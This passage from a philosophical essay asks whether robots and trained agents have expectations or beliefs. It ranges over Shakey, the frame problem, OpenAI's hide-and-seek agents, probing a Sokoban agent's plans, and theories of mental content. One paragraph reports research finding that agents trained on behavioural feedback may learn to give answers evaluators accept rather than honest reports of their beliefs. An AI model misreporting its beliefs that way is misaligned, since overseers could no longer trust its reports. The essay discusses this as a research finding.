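It is harder to say whether this robot had beliefs in Fodor's sense. Before it acted, something in it represented the other robot falling into the hole, and this affected what it did. But the representation was more like a moving map than a sentence. Shakey's list could contain the statement that a box was in one of two rooms, but a simulator has to put the box in a specific place, so it could handle this uncertainty only by running twice, once for each room. A representationalist who accepts maps as well as sentences can still say that Winfield's robot expected the fall.

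Robohub's *Ethical robots* connects this design with Dennett's Tower of Generate and Test, which ranks creatures by how they find out what works. The reflex droid would be on the lowest floor and the habit droid on the next. The planner would be one floor higher, with creatures that test actions in an inner model first, so they can discard a bad idea before it kills anyone.

Few robots had used predictions this way for moral ends. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given a robot even limited moral principles, and they noted that existing designs for ethical robots relied on logic. Winfield did not claim that the 2014 robot was ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

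Later experiments support his caution. In one, a person had to choose the correct one of two buttons. A robot predicted which button the person was heading for, and if it was the wrong one, waved its arms and pointed out the right one. The researchers also made a competitive version, which used its predictions to pursue its own reward. So predicting what will happen to people doesn't make a robot kind. In the terms of the devaluation experiments with rats, the researchers had changed what the robot wanted, but not what it expected its actions to do.

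### Working out what matters

Any action has far more consequences than anyone could list, most of them unimportant, and a machine has to deal with this however it makes predictions. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes came across a technical version of this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. A logical description of what an action changes doesn't imply anything about what it leaves alone. If Shakey goes through a door, it doesn't follow that the boxes are still where they were without another statement that going through doors doesn't move boxes.

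This was a practical problem at SRI. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, complained that the original planning system had to prove every unchanged and irrelevant fact again after each step. With 170 statements and a five-step plan, that would mean about 850 proofs, nearly all of them confirming that a fact had not changed.

STRIPS avoids this by assuming that everything an action doesn't delete is still true, but this means a false statement could stay on the list. SRI's engineers saw that a program that moves the robot must update its position, but wondered what else it should update, such as a statement that the robot is next to a box. They decided that each action would update only certain basic statements, such as those about position. Every other statement came with a note of the basic ones it depended on, and the system deleted the statement if any of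 those was no longer on the list.

Fodor later argued that assuming most things stay the same only works if you have already chosen the right words. He invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching on the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Shakey had no part in choosing its words. Its programmers had given it suitable ones, like "room" and "box", so most statements on its list stayed true when it moved.

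Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes three robots that fail in different ways. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but hadn't worked out that the bomb would come along. STRIPS could make the same mistake if its description of pulling the wagon included the battery's movement but not the bomb's.

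The designers' next robot, R1D1, works out the consequences of its actions before acting. The bomb explodes just after it has proved that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and has started working out how often the wheels will turn. So the designers build R2D1, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant, and the bomb explodes again.

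R2D1 is named after R2-D2, and Dennett says that anyone who wants to build a robot as perceptive and quick as that droid must solve the frame problem. Locking a door in Mos Eisley moves a bolt, makes the room a little stuffier and adds one to the number of locked doors in the street. It also makes a trooper likely to walk past instead of coming in. A droid that foresaw only the first three effects would be right about all of them but have no reason to lock the door. If it considered every effect in turn, it might not finish before the trooper came in.

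The planner droid avoids this problem because its engineer had already decided that it should consider only entry, capture and noise. A simulator can work out some effects without a specific rule for each. If you pull a simulated wagon carrying a battery and a bomb, both move, even though nobody wrote a rule about bombs. But this works only if the simulation includes the bomb. Winfield and his colleagues decided what to include in their robot's simulator and chose falls and collisions as the results to watch for.

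Fodor thought that almost anything we know can turn out to be relevant to anything else, and he doubted that rules for manipulating sentences could explain how people so often notice what is relevant. Shakey hardly needed this ability, because SRI had kept its world so simple. This could mean that Shakey had no beliefs, or only that it wasn't very intelligent. R1 is a reason to prefer the second conclusion, because it seems natural to say that R1 believed the bomb was on the wagon but didn't think about what would follow, and people make that mistake too.

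## Agents that learned to shut the seekers out

In 2019 Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated players at hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned to push boxes into the doorways of a room and lock them there. This made the hiders a close counterpart of Artoo. Shakey's programmers had chosen its words for doors and boxes, and Winfield's team had decided which dangers their robot would look for. Baker's team did neither, and they also didn't write a rule about doorways or reward the hiders for touching a box.

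### The game and its strategies

In OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, the players share an arena with walls, rooms, boxes and ramps, and can grab objects or lock them in place. The hiders score +1 while all of them are hidden and −1 while a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers score the opposite. Each game starts with a preparation phase, when the seekers can't move and nobody scores. The only other scoring rule penalizes players for going too far outside the play area.

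The players trained by self-play, which means that they improved by competing against one another. Whenever one side found a better strategy, the other had a new problem to solve. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes six stages:

| Games played so far | What the players had learned |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase, hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
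| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps away and lock them first |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later still | Hiders lock every spare box before they build |

OpenAI's designers hadn't known that their simulation allowed some of these strategies, such as riding on a box. Block could say that his machine's programmers had thought of all its puns, but any expectation that a barricade would keep the seekers out didn't come from an engineer filling in a table.

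### What the training put in

The designers gave the players no forward model. Each player had a policy network that chose its next action based on what the player could see and its memory of the game so far. A second network, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. Training made an action more likely if it had led to more reward than the critic had estimated.

A hider that happened to leave a box in a doorway during the preparation phase, and then scored well, would become slightly more likely to do it again. Over millions of games, it could learn to block doorways reliably. This is how the habit droid learned to lock doors. The hiders could therefore prepare for seekers that hadn't yet moved without predicting anything about them.

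The critic did make predictions, and training corrected them when they were wrong. But it predicted points, not what the seekers would do. It was also needed only for training. The hiders would play exactly as before if someone deleted it afterwards, so its estimates are not the hiders' expectations, just as the unread forecasts in the table droid were not that droid's expectations.

The policy network may still have learned to predict the seekers for itself. Such predictions would have been useful, because the simulation gave a player no information about anything out of its sight. A hider behind a barricade could keep track of the seekers only by remembering them and working out where they might have gone.

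In a related test, Baker and his colleagues kept a player in one place while boxes moved out of its sight, then trained a classifier to work out from the player's memory how many had gone each way. The results were weak. This is some evidence that the players were poor at keeping track of things they couldn't see, but a hider could be bad at counting boxes and still have some idea of whether a seeker was likely to get in.

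### Reading an expectation from a network

The inner state of a network is a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. Shakey's engineers could read its list of statements, but activations come without labels. Researchers therefore often use a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read one piece of information from the activations. To look for an expectation about the seekers, an experimenter could:

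1. run several thousand games with trained hiders, saving a hider's activations whenever it locks a box in a doorway;
2. label each set of activations by whether a seeker later got in;
3. train a probe on most of the games to predict the label from the activations;
4. test it on the other games, and compare it with a second probe that receives only what the hider could see.

We need the second probe because the first might do the predicting itself. The hider can see where the box is, and a probe could learn from thousands of games that a box squarely in a doorway keeps seekers out. If both probes do equally well, we have no reason to think the hider worked anything out. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that when researchers train a probe with labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the model of the world is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

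Even if the first probe does much better, the result shows only that the information is present. A network may carry information left over from earlier processing that nothing later uses, a point made in several reviews, including *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). For example, an engineer could give the habit droid a camera that counts the troopers in the alley. If the droid locks the door whenever the count is above zero, a probe might perfectly distinguish two troopers from five, though the difference has no effect on what the droid does.

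For this reason, *Probing Classifiers* (2021) recommends intervening on a network to find out which information it uses. The experimenter would take a hider behind a good barricade and change its activations until the probe read "a seeker will get in", leaving the arena as it was. If the hider then fetched another box or ran to a different room, the state the probe had found would be affecting its behaviour as an expectation should. If the hider did nothing new, the probe had probably found something the hider didn't use. The experimenter should also try random changes of the same size, because even a meaningless change can make a network behave oddly.

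### A Sokoban player that plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this kind of investigation on an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player walks around an 8 × 8 grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. Some pushes can't be undone, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible.

Like the hiders, this agent learned from rewards and had no built-in model of its world. It trained for 250 million moves. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and runs three times before each move.

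For each square, Bush and colleagues looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Their simplest probes read only the 32 numbers for that square, and did far better than probes that read the grid directly. When they drew the answers for all the squares as arrows, they usually saw connected paths from the boxes to the targets.

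The paths sometimes changed before the agent acted on them. In one puzzle, the agent first planned to push a box along an obvious but impossible route, then changed the plan to a longer route that worked. In another test, the researchers made the agent wait five moves at the start of each puzzle, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation. The plans they decoded became better predictions of what it would eventually do.

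They then changed the plans. To score a possible answer, a probe multiplies each of the 32 activations by a weight and adds up the results. If *g* stands for the activations and *w* for the weights, the score is *w* · *g*. The researchers added *w* to the activations, which made the new score

*w* · (*g* + *w*) = *w* · *g* + |*w*|².

The last term is always positive, so the probe's score for that answer goes up. They wanted to find out what the agent then does, which is a separate question.

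They designed puzzles with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. In one set, the routes were for the agent, and in the other, they were for a box. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. Each set had 200 puzzles, and these were the success rates:

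| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between sets. The clearest result is for the boxes in the third layer, where random weights almost never worked and the probe's weights worked four times out of five.

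The agent's development also suggests that it was using these plans. Bush and colleagues examined versions of the agent from the first 50 million moves of training. The better they could decode a version's plans, the more extra puzzles that version solved when it had time to wait.

Richens and colleagues worry that this sort of argument may be circular, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly when we change its model of the world is close to assuming that it has one. But the Sokoban researchers didn't assume the agent would respond sensibly. It could have ignored the changes or got stuck, and when they changed the box's route in the first layer, more than 40% of attempts failed.

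I think the results show that learning from rewards alone can produce something much more like the planner than the habit droid.

It is less clear that they reveal an expectation. Boxes in Sokoban move only when the agent pushes them, so a state that represents a box moving right might be a prediction or an intention. When the researchers changed that state, the agent changed the world to match it, whereas a belief that doesn't match the world should itself change.

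Hide-and-seek would allow a cleaner test, because the seekers move independently. If an experimenter made a hider represent that a seeker was about to get in, the representation would normally be false, and the hider would prepare for an intruder who never came.

Such a test would also be harder to carry out because hide-and-seek has no grid. The Sokoban network has a separate place for every square of the grid, so the researchers knew where to look. They also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in any ordinary environment.

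### What an agent's choices reveal

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an inner model, because the world is its own best model and a machine can keep looking at it. The theorem by Richens and colleagues described earlier limits this idea, because it shows that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a model of its world, which its choices reveal.

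The theorem also requires a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and probabilities that never change, and an agent whose choices involve no randomness.

To see how the extraction works, let *P* be the chance that searchers come in after a droid locks the door. We give the droid a goal covering the next 20 times it locks the door, and it must first press one of two buttons. With the left button, it succeeds if the searchers come in at most *r* times, and with the right button, it succeeds if they come in more often than that. The droid should press whichever button is more likely to bring success.

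If *P* is 0.1, the chance of at most one entry is 39%, and the chance of at most two is 68%. A perfect droid therefore presses the right button when *r* is 1 and the left button when *r* is 2. Someone who had never seen a patrol could work out from this change of button that *P* is between about 0.08 and 0.13.

Each of these trials counts as two steps of the goal, and pressing the button counts as one more. If we use *k* trials, the error bound given earlier for goals of up to *n* steps becomes

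√( *P*(1 − *P*) / (*k*(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent, with δ = 0, this bound equals the standard error of estimating *P* by watching *k* real patrols. Longer goals make the error smaller, and a less capable agent makes it larger. With 20 trials and a *P* of 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 for a perfect droid and 0.09 for one that succeeds half as often as it could.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the extracted probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

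*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* uses a simpler choice. We could ask the droid to bet either that the searchers will come in the next time it locks the door, or that they will stay out a certain number of times in a row. If *P* is 10%, there is a 10.9% chance that they will stay out 21 times in a row and a 9.8% chance that they will stay out 22 times. The droid should bet on a run of 21 but not on a run of 22, and from those choices we can infer that *P* is between about 9.9% and 10.3%. We can also recover the model of an agent that sometimes chooses at random, provided that it succeeds more than half as often as the best possible agent.

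That extension also covers agents that can't see everything, but only if their goals are about what really happens. An agent whose goals are only about what it observes may not need to know about the world behind its observations. A droid that wanted never to see a trooper could switch off its camera. Goyal and Yadav show in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* that, if the experimenter can restart the world, an agent that does as well as possible on enough goals must still encode a model of how its observations will change.

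None of these proofs shows that the agent plans with its model, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what it knows.

### Why the hiders escape the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to the hiders, because it requires an agent that can take on many different goals, and a hider has only one. Its network has no input for a new goal, so nobody can ask it to bet on how many seekers will get in.

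An agent whose goal depends only on its next action is exempt for a different reason. It has to pick the best action, but it doesn't have to estimate how good that action is. If locking the door has no downside, it is the right choice whether it lowers the chance of entry from 80% to 10% or only to 70%. The hiders' goals extend beyond their next action, since they build barricades before anyone can score and benefit only later.

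Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much we can learn from an agent with one long-range goal. They considered a world with *n* states and *m* actions, about which we know nothing to begin with. If someone tells us which policy earns the most reward, we gain exactly

*n* log₂ *m* bits

of information about the world.

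The proof relies on a symmetry. A policy assigns one of *m* actions to each of *n* states, so there are *mⁿ* possible policies. If we swap the effects of two actions in some state, a world where one policy is best becomes a world where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible worlds, and finding out which is best reduces the number of possible worlds by a factor of *mⁿ*.

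In a world with 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full model of that world would need 1,900 independent probabilities, so we gain only about a fortieth of a bit per probability. In the simplest version of Artoo's problem, with one situation and two actions, we gain one bit and learn only that locking the door is better than not locking it.

We can extract even this much information only if we already know the policy is the best one. The reflex droid's rule would give us the same bit. So information of this kind doesn't show that an agent expects anything, just as a tide table's accuracy doesn't show that the table expects the tide. Hide-and-seek is also more complicated than the worlds in the proof, where a single agent sees everything and needs no memory.

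*World Models in Pieces* (2026) suggests a more realistic standard than a complete model. In a very large world, no agent could be good at everything, and an agent has to learn only the parts that matter to its goals. Whether seekers can get past a locked box matters a great deal to a hider. If the hiders learned any part of a model, this is one of the first parts to check for, although good results alone don't guarantee that the model is right.

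### Which droid the hiders resemble

On this evidence, the hiders are most like the habit droid, because they learned in the same way and their skill was hard to use elsewhere. When OpenAI gave them new tasks, some of which involved building, they did better than untrained agents on many of them but didn't learn them much faster. They could position boxes precisely to make a shelter in hide-and-seek, but needed a lot more training to do this in other settings. A planner with a good model of boxes should have adapted more easily.

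This isn't conclusive, because the Sokoban agent also learned from rewards and seems to have become a planner. The hiders needed millions of games to learn each strategy, but they could still have been making predictions once they had learned it.

We have little reason to compare the hiders with the mind-reader. A seeker can't move a locked box whatever it concludes, so a hider has nothing to gain from predicting that conclusion. Artoo's safety, however, depended on what the trooper in Mos Eisley chose to do, because the trooper could have broken down the door.

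Some of the tests that separated the four droids would also work on these agents. An experimenter could stop the training, then let the seekers unlock boxes, as if they had a key. If a hider saw a seeker unlock a box once and stopped relying on barricades for the rest of the game, it would be behaving more like the planner. It would be harder to test whether a hider stopped barricading doorways once it wanted to be found, because changing what it wants would mean retraining it.

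Even if we trained the hiders to tell us what they expect, they might not report it honestly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an agent that reports its beliefs honestly. Even if the feedback is always correct, the agent may learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept. Rewarding the hiders for correctly forecasting whether a seeker would get in might also give them an expectation they didn't have before.

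The most direct test would be to find a state in the hider that seems to predict a seeker getting in, change it, and see what the hider does. Baker and his colleagues didn't try this. Even if the hider's behavior changed as expected, we would still need a reason to say the state was about seekers and not just about gaps between boxes.

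## The fooled bacterium: what makes a state about the door, and able to be wrong

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that follows it swims down into the sediment, away from oxygen that would poison it. But if someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may follow that instead and swim up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed this case in *Misrepresentation* (1986) because he was looking for a simple mistake that occurs in nature.

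The bacterium dies, but it is less clear that it has made a mistake. Its magnets are wrong if they represent the direction of safe water, but accurate if they represent only the direction of the local magnetic field. The same problem arose with the hiders, because a state that seems to be about seekers might only be about gaps between boxes.

Suppose Artoo has a sensor that reads 1 when the bolt is across and 0 when it isn't. A reading of 1 puts Artoo into an inner state, which we can call L, and Artoo stays where it is for as long as L lasts. The content of L might be that the sensor reads 1, that the door is locked, or that Artoo is safe from the searchers. L occurs in all four of these situations:

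| Situation | The sensor reads 1 | The door is locked | Artoo is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | true | true | true |
| The sensor has jammed at 1 and the bolt is open | true | false | false |
| The same, but the door has rusted shut | true | false | true |
| The bolt is across, but the searchers have a key | true | true | false |

The bar magnet is like the jammed sensor. Moving the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, where magnetic north leads upwards, would be more like giving the searchers a key. The magnets would point north correctly and still lead the bacterium into the oxygen.

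If L represents only the sensor reading, it is never wrong in these situations. That gives us reason to doubt that L represents only the reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers often regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation.

### What an indicator is supposed to indicate

Dretske began with a kind of meaning that can't be wrong, which he called natural meaning, or indication. When a doorbell rings, it normally means that somebody is pressing the button. If a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ring doesn't mean this, because nobody is there. One event indicates a condition only if the condition holds and, given normal background conditions, the event never happens without it. So a jammed sensor indicates nothing about the door, rather than wrongly indicating that it is locked.

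Dretske then proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Something can have a function without performing it. A damaged heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood. When a short circuit sets off the doorbell, the bell still has the function of indicating a visitor, so it misrepresents whether someone is there. L would likewise misrepresent the door when the sensor jams.

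But the bell has its function only because people gave it one, and Dretske wanted functions that don't depend on anybody's purposes. Natural selection seems to provide them. The magnets helped the bacterium's ancestors survive by indicating where the oxygen-free water was, but they did this by indicating magnetic north, and selection favoured both equally. Dretske accepted that we can't tell from this history which of the two is the function, so the bacterium is not a clear case of error.

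A second way of finding safe water, such as detecting darkness, wouldn't settle what the bacterium's inner state represents. The state might represent safe water, but it might equally represent "magnetic north or dim light".

Dretske's solution was learning. Suppose Artoo keeps learning new signs of a locked door. At first only the sensor produces L. Later Artoo also goes into L when it hears a bolt slide, when a handle won't turn, or when Threepio reports that the door is locked. Artoo could keep adding signs without limit, so no fixed list of them gives the content of L. The signs have the locked door in common, so L is about the locked door. When the sensor jams, it misleads Artoo, and L is false.

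Critics doubt that this works. At any given time Artoo has learned only a limited number of signs, so L might still represent that one of those signs is present. Fodor objected that Dretske also needs a moment when the learning stops and mistakes become possible, and that any choice of moment would be arbitrary. If the sensor sometimes jammed while Artoo was still learning, L might have been wrong on those occasions, or the jams might have helped give L the content "locked door or jammed sensor".

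Requiring learning also seems to imply that an animal's inborn senses can't misrepresent anything. Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement, but he still thought a state's content could explain an animal's behaviour only if the animal had acquired it by learning. By that standard, the habit droid and the hide-and-seek players have a better claim to beliefs than Shakey, whose symbols came from its programmers.

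Feser (2010) points out another difficulty that Dretske admitted. It isn't obvious how Dretske's account applies where no biological need is at stake, although he thought he might be able to extend it. A droid has no biological needs, so the account would cover it only if that extension worked.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory requires less than an open-ended ability to learn. The system must produce its result in response to a range of inputs, and learning, selection or design must have given it the function of producing that result. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes may barely qualify. Artoo with one bolt sensor is rather like the first plant, and would be a stronger candidate if it could also hear the bolt.

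### The disjunction problem

"Locked door or jammed sensor" is an example of what Fodor called the disjunction problem. A disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or". Fodor raised the problem against the simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On the simple theory, the fox is one of the causes of this type of thought, so the thought must have meant "a cat or a small fox", and Joan was right. Every apparent mistake turns out to be correct on this theory, because whatever caused it becomes part of the thought's content.

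Fodor's solution was to ask which causes depend on which. A cow in the distance may cause someone to think "horse", but only because horses cause that thought. Horses would still cause it if nobody ever mistook a cow for a horse. Fodor held that this one-way dependence makes the thought about horses.

Fodor's test is harder to apply to the jammed sensor than it looks. Suppose the sensor is an electrical contact that the bolt closes when it slides across, and grit has jammed the contact shut. If L means that the door is locked, the grit should be able to produce L only because the bolt can. But if someone filed down the bolt so that it no longer reached the contact, the grit would still produce L. The bolt and the grit both produce L by closing the contact, so the test seems to imply that L is about the closed contact, in which case the grit never causes a mistake.

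We could answer that the contact is there only because an engineer wanted to detect bolts, so without bolts there would have been no sensor for the grit to jam. But this explains the content of L by the sensor's purpose, and Fodor was trying to do without purposes. His test works better for a droid that learns, because it would stop relying on the contact if it found that the contact had nothing to do with locked doors anymore. The effect of the grit would then depend on the effect of the bolt.

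Dennett thinks the problem remains even for people. A person's thought might be about horses, or about horses and anything that looks much like one. Dennett doesn't see how Fodor's test could decide between these without considering what the thought is for.

### What the state's users need

The philosopher Ruth Millikan looks at what happens after the state occurs. In her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, which acts on it. A beaver that slaps the water with its tail is a producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are consumers. What the slap represents depends on what had to be true for diving to help beavers in the past, often enough to preserve the habit. Diving helped when there was danger nearby, so a slap represents danger at the time and place of the slap.

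*Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into the trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. These are the right responses to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so the calls represent those predators.

Millikan's theory doesn't require the signal to be reliable. Even if most tail slaps were false alarms, diving might save enough beavers to be worth the effort, and the slap would still represent danger. On Dretske's definition, a slap that often occurred when there was no danger wouldn't indicate danger.

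Lining up with a magnetic field benefits the bacterium only when it leads to water with little oxygen. For Millikan, that water is therefore what the magnets represent, and the bar magnet causes a genuine error. In the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, DeLancey likewise says that the magnets direct the bacterium away from oxygen, not towards north. DeLancey adds that a state like this both describes the world and directs action, as the beaver's slap does. L does both too, since it registers something about the door and keeps Artoo in the room.

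Real bacteria give this approach some support. Researchers from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and Iowa State University studied a pond in Massachusetts where one bacterium responds to high oxygen by swimming the opposite way from its northern relatives. If both kinds survive by swimming as they do, the same magnetic direction leads one to suitable water and the other away from it. To discover that, we would have to know how each bacterium uses its magnets, not just examine the magnets themselves.

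In Artoo, the consumer of L is whatever decides between staying and leaving. Whenever staying has worked in the past, it was because nobody could get in, so Millikan's theory suggests that L represents safety rather than the position of the bolt. L is false if the sensor has jammed and the door is open, but true, although only by luck, if the door has rusted shut.

But staying succeeds only if it's also true that the searchers have no key, their blasters are too weak for the door, and nobody sets fire to the building. It would be strange if L represented all of this. The philosopher Karen Neander made a similar objection using frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. Snapping at a fly doesn't help the frog if the fly carries a disease or a crow is standing nearby, but we wouldn't say that the frog's brain represents the absence of crows. Millikan replied that the producer must also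 be sensitive to information about whatever the state represents, and frogs' eyes aren't sensitive to anything so specific. By the same reasoning, L can't be about keys if nothing that produces it responds to them.

Neander's own theory relies much more on this sensitivity. She thinks a sensory state represents what the system has the function of responding to when it produces the state. A frog's eyes respond to small, dark, moving things and not to how nourishing they are, so the frog represents something small, dark and moving. Its eyes also respond to light, but selection favoured this as a means of responding to things in front of the frog, which is why the state isn't about light.

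If we let the engineer's choice of sensor take the place of natural selection, Neander's theory implies that L represents the bolt being across, because the sensor responds to the closed contact only as a means of responding to the bolt and doesn't respond to safety at all. Millikan and Neander would agree that L is false when a jammed sensor reads 1 and the door is open. If the door has rusted shut, L is true for Millikan but false for Neander. They might also disagree about the searchers with the key. L is clearly true for Neander, because the bolt is across, but whether it is true for Millikan depends on how much of Artoo's safety L can represent.

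A sensor that has always been wrong is harder to explain. Suppose a factory fits every sensor slightly too close to the door frame, so that it reads 1 whenever a door is shut, and every droid of this model has always gone into L at shut doors. If L represents what it regularly occurs with, it represents a shut door, and these droids are never mistaken. But it seems possible that they mistakenly take every shut door to be locked. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, makes this kind of objection using colours. Perhaps nothing has the colours we see, and our experiences are wrong in the same way every time. She argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this, and that it counts heavily against them.

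What the droids do next might help show what L means. If they want to leave but give up on a shut door without trying the handle, they are treating it as locked. That could be enough for an interpretationist, but Dretske would still have to explain how L came to mean "locked" if it had never indicated a locked door.

### Borrowed meanings

Searle would object that the states inside a machine have only the meaning that its designers and users give them, just as ink marks mean something only because people write and read them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. Human thoughts have original intentionality, because they are about things without anyone having to interpret them.

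Dennett replies with the example of a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. If it accepts a worthless metal disc, it has made a mistake, but only because its owners want quarters. Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where some quarter-balboa coins have the same size, weight and metal as quarters. If the new owners choose the machine because it accepts these coins, it becomes a balboa detector, and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

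Searle could agree with all of this, but Dennett thinks that human thoughts get their meaning in a comparable way. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the 25th century and builds a robot to carry the capsule. For 400 years the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with rival robots. It makes its own plans, some of which may harm the sleeper. If its states still have only borrowed meaning because somebody built it to protect him, then ours do too, because natural selection shaped us as machines for preserving our genes.

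Dennett thinks natural selection can give states meaning, despite the obvious objection that it has no intentions. He agrees that nobody intended hearts to pump blood in the way an engineer intends a sensor to detect bolts. But selection favoured hearts for pumping and not for the sound they make, and he thinks a design has a function if selection favoured it for one effect rather than another. He also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that where the history doesn't settle what a state is for, there is no further fact about what it means, whether the state is in a person or a drinks machine.

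Dretske wanted there to be such a fact, and he agreed with Searle that today's computers lack the kind of meaning our thoughts have. But he thought an artifact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't leave the factory with it. On Searle's view, a droid that had learned for itself what locked doors are like would still lack original intentionality, just like a droid that got its rule from an engineer.

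A theory that relies on a history of learning, selection or design has trouble with things that have no such history. Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and by chance assembles an exact copy of Artoo. The copy would lock the door just as Artoo does, but on such a theory nothing in it would have a function yet, so none of its states would be about the door. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a human version, Swampman, in 1987. Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman would have no thoughts even though he talked just like Davidson. Millikan and Neander maintain that this intuition is wrong. Others define functions differently. For Nanay, roughly, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, even if the trait has never done it in that organism or its ancestors.

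### The missing coin

Davidson argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that a believer needs more than a state that can be wrong. He thought it must also have the concept of a belief, and so must understand that beliefs can be false.

Suppose I believe that there is a coin in my pocket. I empty the pocket, find no coin and am surprised. In Davidson's view, to be surprised I must be aware of the contrast between what I believed and what I believe now, not just lose the earlier belief. This awareness involves believing that my earlier belief was false, a second-order belief that requires the concept of belief. Davidson thinks that any single belief requires a large stock of others, and that nobody could have such a stock without being open to surprises like this. It follows that having any beliefs requires having the concept of belief.

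A creature can be startled without any of this. If the table droid jumped back and beeped at a break-in, it would at most be startled.

Davidson also thought that the concept of belief requires language. To have the concept, I must understand that the world may differ from what I think, and he suggested that people come to understand this by communicating about things they can both perceive. He compared this to measuring distance, where someone bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but needs a second viewpoint to work out how far away it is. He admitted that he didn't know how to show that communication is the only way to get the idea of objective truth.

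### A surprise of 3.3 bits

Information theory has its own measure of surprise, which a simple machine can calculate. If the machine gives an event a probability of *p* and the event happens, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. The planner put the chance of entry through a locked door at 0.1, so:

- if the searchers come in, the surprise is −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.3 bits;
- if the door stays shut, it is −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits.

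A planner that put the chance at 0.7 would register only 0.5 bits when the door opened, but 1.7 bits if it stayed shut.

Such prediction errors can change what a droid does. Say the planner got its figure of 0.1 by counting ten patrols, one of which came in. If the next patrol also comes in, the count becomes two out of eleven, and the planner will raise its estimate to about 0.18. Another entry after that would produce a surprise of about 2.5 bits. After enough entries, the planner would stop locking doors.

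Davidson would still not call this surprise, because the droid can compare a number with an event without representing the number as its own opinion or having any idea of what it is to be wrong. Unlike my belief about the coin, which was false, the droid's estimate may have been right. If one patrol in ten gets in, 0.1 is exactly right, and the planner will still register 3.3 bits each time one does.

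An engineer could add code that compares the old estimate with the new one and stores the message "my estimate was too low". This message looks more like a belief about a belief, but the droid might not use it. Even if it did, Davidson would want evidence that the droid grasped the difference between an estimate and the truth.

Davidson would probably compare the droid to a heat-seeking missile. Someone who doesn't know how the missile works may have no better way to explain its path than to say that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that turning will help. Davidson thinks this explanation could be justified but would be false. The missile's designers had that desire and those beliefs, and the missile lacks the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have. Artoo, as the film portrays it, has a much stronger claim to belief than the planner. It understands what people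 tell it and argues with Threepio, and Davidson holds that linguistic communication is enough to show that a creature has the concept of belief.

### Dogs that change their minds

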